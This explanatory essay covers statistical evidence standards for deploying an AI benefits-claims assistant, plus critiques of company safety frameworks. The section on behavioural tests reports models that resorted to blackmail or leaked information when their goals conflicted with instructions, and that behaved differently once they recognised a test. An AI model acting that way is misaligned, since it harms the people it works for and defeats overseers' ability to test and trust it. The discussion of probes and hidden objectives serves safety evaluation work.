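Some failures are so harmful that even a low rate matters. An assistant might, for example, wrongly cut off all of a household's income. If this happens with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

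| Cases with no serious failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even if none of the invented paper's 500 test cases had contained a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would have about 600 serious failures a year.

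The bound is also optimistic. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/*n*, so the agency would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the experts checking the drafts notice only 80% of serious failures, the agency needs 3,750 cases with no detected failures instead of 3,000. Ten claims that depend on the same rule may provide little more information than one. And if the developers change the model, the old cases show only how the previous version performed.

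A human check can make the numbers more manageable. Suppose that the agency wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims to end with a household wrongly losing all its income because of a faulty draft. Testing this directly would take 30,000 clean cases. A safety case for a pilot could take a shorter route:

- **Claim:** the rate of this harm is below 1 in 10,000 while a second person checks every denial.
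- **Argument:** the harm occurs only if the assistant makes the error and the reviewers miss it, so its rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed.
- **Evidence:** experts found no such error in 3,000 silently drafted decisions, which puts the error rate below 1 in 1,000. Reviewers caught all 30 errors that researchers had planted, which puts the share missed below about 10%.

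Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the agency can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

Planting errors is the weak step, because the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the assistant made no serious errors in 3,000 cases, researchers have no real examples to copy. They could use errors from past appeals, but reviewers who caught all 30 planted errors might still miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake in a fluent draft.

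### How AI developers justify their safeguards

Developers of the most capable models worry about harms that could be catastrophic the first time they occur, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Many have published frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and controlling such risks. Like framework papers, these policies combine several safeguards and conclude that the result is acceptably safe.

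In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unsolved technical problems do not fully explain the low scores.

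The frameworks were especially weak on the link between safeguards and acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't state an acceptable probability of such harm. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Some promised to test their safeguards, but none showed that its safeguards met its own thresholds. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

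Outside review doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A company could pass such a review even if its safeguards didn't work.

Some companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. That reasoning may be correct for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

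These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good internal practice but a short document would score badly, while one could score well with detailed promises that it went on to break. Another team might have weighted the criteria differently. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic's next version, from February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Nobody has shown that companies with higher-scoring frameworks cause less harm, so the assessment is better evidence that the frameworks lack justification than that the companies are dangerous.

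### What behavioural tests can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that even with better targets, tests of a model's behaviour can't verify some safety claims. In their view, such tests can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. They cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could distinguish tests from real use.

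The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of what will happen in use, so it also fails if a model acts differently when tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 3,000 test cases without a failure would reveal little about its behavior in use.

Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean record can't prove absence, but it can still make a hidden objective less likely. Suppose that an expert gives a 10% chance that a model has one, and that a model with one would conceal it throughout the tests with probability *h*. After a clean record, the chance is

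0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9).

| Chance of concealing it throughout (*h*) | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

The tests have some value unless concealment always works. But nobody knows *h*, and it may rise as models improve. Testers can try to lower it by making tests harder to recognise. Silent running helps because the model receives the same real claims it would receive in deployment. However, it would not expose a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances that did not arise during the run.

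Seth and Sankarapu also want developers to supply evidence from inside the model. One method is a probe, a simple program trained to detect a property from the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 responses would catch 95 to 99 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

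When a probe detects no deception, some may still be present, because the probe learns from examples researchers already have and may miss a different kind. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a game in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to data. The teams differed in both tools and data access, so the comparison can't show how much the tools helped.

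Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three methods to agree: probes, experiments that alter a model's internal activity, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. If a pilot shows that this doesn't work, they would have governments ask developers to prove less. That is sensible, though it leaves the most serious claims unproven for now. Their account of what governments currently demand is less secure, because they checked only four of the 21 laws and other documents in their survey against the original legal texts.

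The argument applies only partly to a benefits agency, because most of the claims the agency needs are about bias and robustness, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for those. The agency should avoid claiming that the model has no hidden objectives. It can instead limit the damage a model with hidden objectives could do, by not letting it send letters or change records and by having a person check every denial.

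### Who should have to prove what

A demanding standard also has drawbacks, most obviously delay. If the invented framework really does cut wrongful denials from 6% of claims to 4%, an agency that decides 50,000 claims a month will wrongly deny 1,000 extra people for every month it waits, and the harm to them is as real as the harm a bad framework would cause.

But the agency doesn't know that the framework works, and medicine has adopted packages based on early results that larger studies failed to confirm. A trial also delays the framework less than a ban would, since half the offices get it immediately. The harm from waiting is a good reason to start the trial early and keep it short, but it would justify skipping the trial only if earlier evidence were already strong.

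Another objection is that strict rules favour rich organisations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes allowed more time without fixing this. The EU acknowledges in its regulation that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and it extends some of the help for small firms to slightly larger ones.

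The graded standard reduces this problem by matching the evidence required to the use. A small university team can word its claims carefully, repeat its runs and publish the components of its score. The agency that wants to rely on the system runs the expensive field trial, and several agencies could share one. A small agency with no partners would still be at a disadvantage, and might have to keep its human fallback for longer than a large one. Regulators could also accept good trial results in place of some of the paperwork.

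The objection about rare harms is partly correct. No one will collect 3 million cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, so a standard that required them would amount to a ban. An agency can often make the failure less serious instead. For example, if payments continued for 30 days after a denial, a household would have time to get a mistake corrected before it lost any income. But when a harm is catastrophic, irreversible and impossible to limit, an agency can't assume a system is safe just because safety is hard to prove.

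These objections are strongest against a rule that treats every safeguard alike. Adopting a safeguard on weak evidence is often sensible if the safeguard is cheap, easy to remove, unlikely to cause harm and not a replacement for another protection. The agency should still record what the safeguard does and set a date for deciding whether to keep it.

The same evidence may be far too weak to justify deploying a riskier system. Take an output filter that has a 60% chance of halving an assistant's wrongful denials, from 9% of claims to 4.5%, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected rate with the filter is

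0.6 × 4.5% + 0.4 × 9% = 6.3%.

An office that already uses the assistant should add the filter, because its expected rate of wrongful denials falls from 9% to 6.3%. In another office, caseworkers write their own decisions and wrongly deny 6% of claims. If that office adopts the assistant because it expects the filter to make the assistant safe, its expected rate rises from 6% to 6.3%, and there is a 40% chance that it rises to 9%. Adopting the assistant with the filter would not raise its expected rate if the filter had at least a two-thirds chance of working.

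Whoever wants to increase the risk should bear the burden of proof. Adding a filter to a system that will run anyway requires little evidence, but anyone who uses the filter to justify releasing a stronger model, cutting the caseworkers' reading time or dropping the second check on denials needs a great deal more.

### What the invented paper may be used for

As written, the invented paper doesn't meet even the standard for discussion, because it says the assistant is ready for use in benefits offices and credits reweighting with a gain that nobody has shown it caused. Other researchers can reasonably cite the paper and build on it once those claims are reworded.

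The framework is close to qualifying for a low-stakes pilot. The authors report the three parts of the score, though only in an appendix, but they still have to describe the baseline, repeat the training several times, switch off the filter to see what changes, and confirm that they set the test cases aside before copying any records. If the gain holds up in these checks, an agency could run the assistant silently on new claims. It should run the plain model with the same budget on those claims too, since the framework's lead over that model was only 0.03 and may be due to chance.

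The paper doesn't support a high-stakes pilot. No outside team has rerun the main comparison, nobody has tested whether caseworkers catch the drafts that the filter misses, and 500 stored cases are too few to show that serious failures are rare. The silent run could supply much of the missing evidence. Sixty offices handling 50 claims each would provide 3,000 claims in a month, and experts would need 500 hours to check the drafts at ten minutes each. Caseworkers' reliance on the drafts would have to be tested in the randomised trial.

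The output filter is a partial exception. In the second team's experiment, it raised the score from 0.71 to 0.82 without fine-tuning. An office that already uses a similar drafting model could add the filter now, as long as every blocked draft goes to a caseworker and someone counts how many blocked drafts were good. An office whose caseworkers write their own decisions should let them keep doing so.
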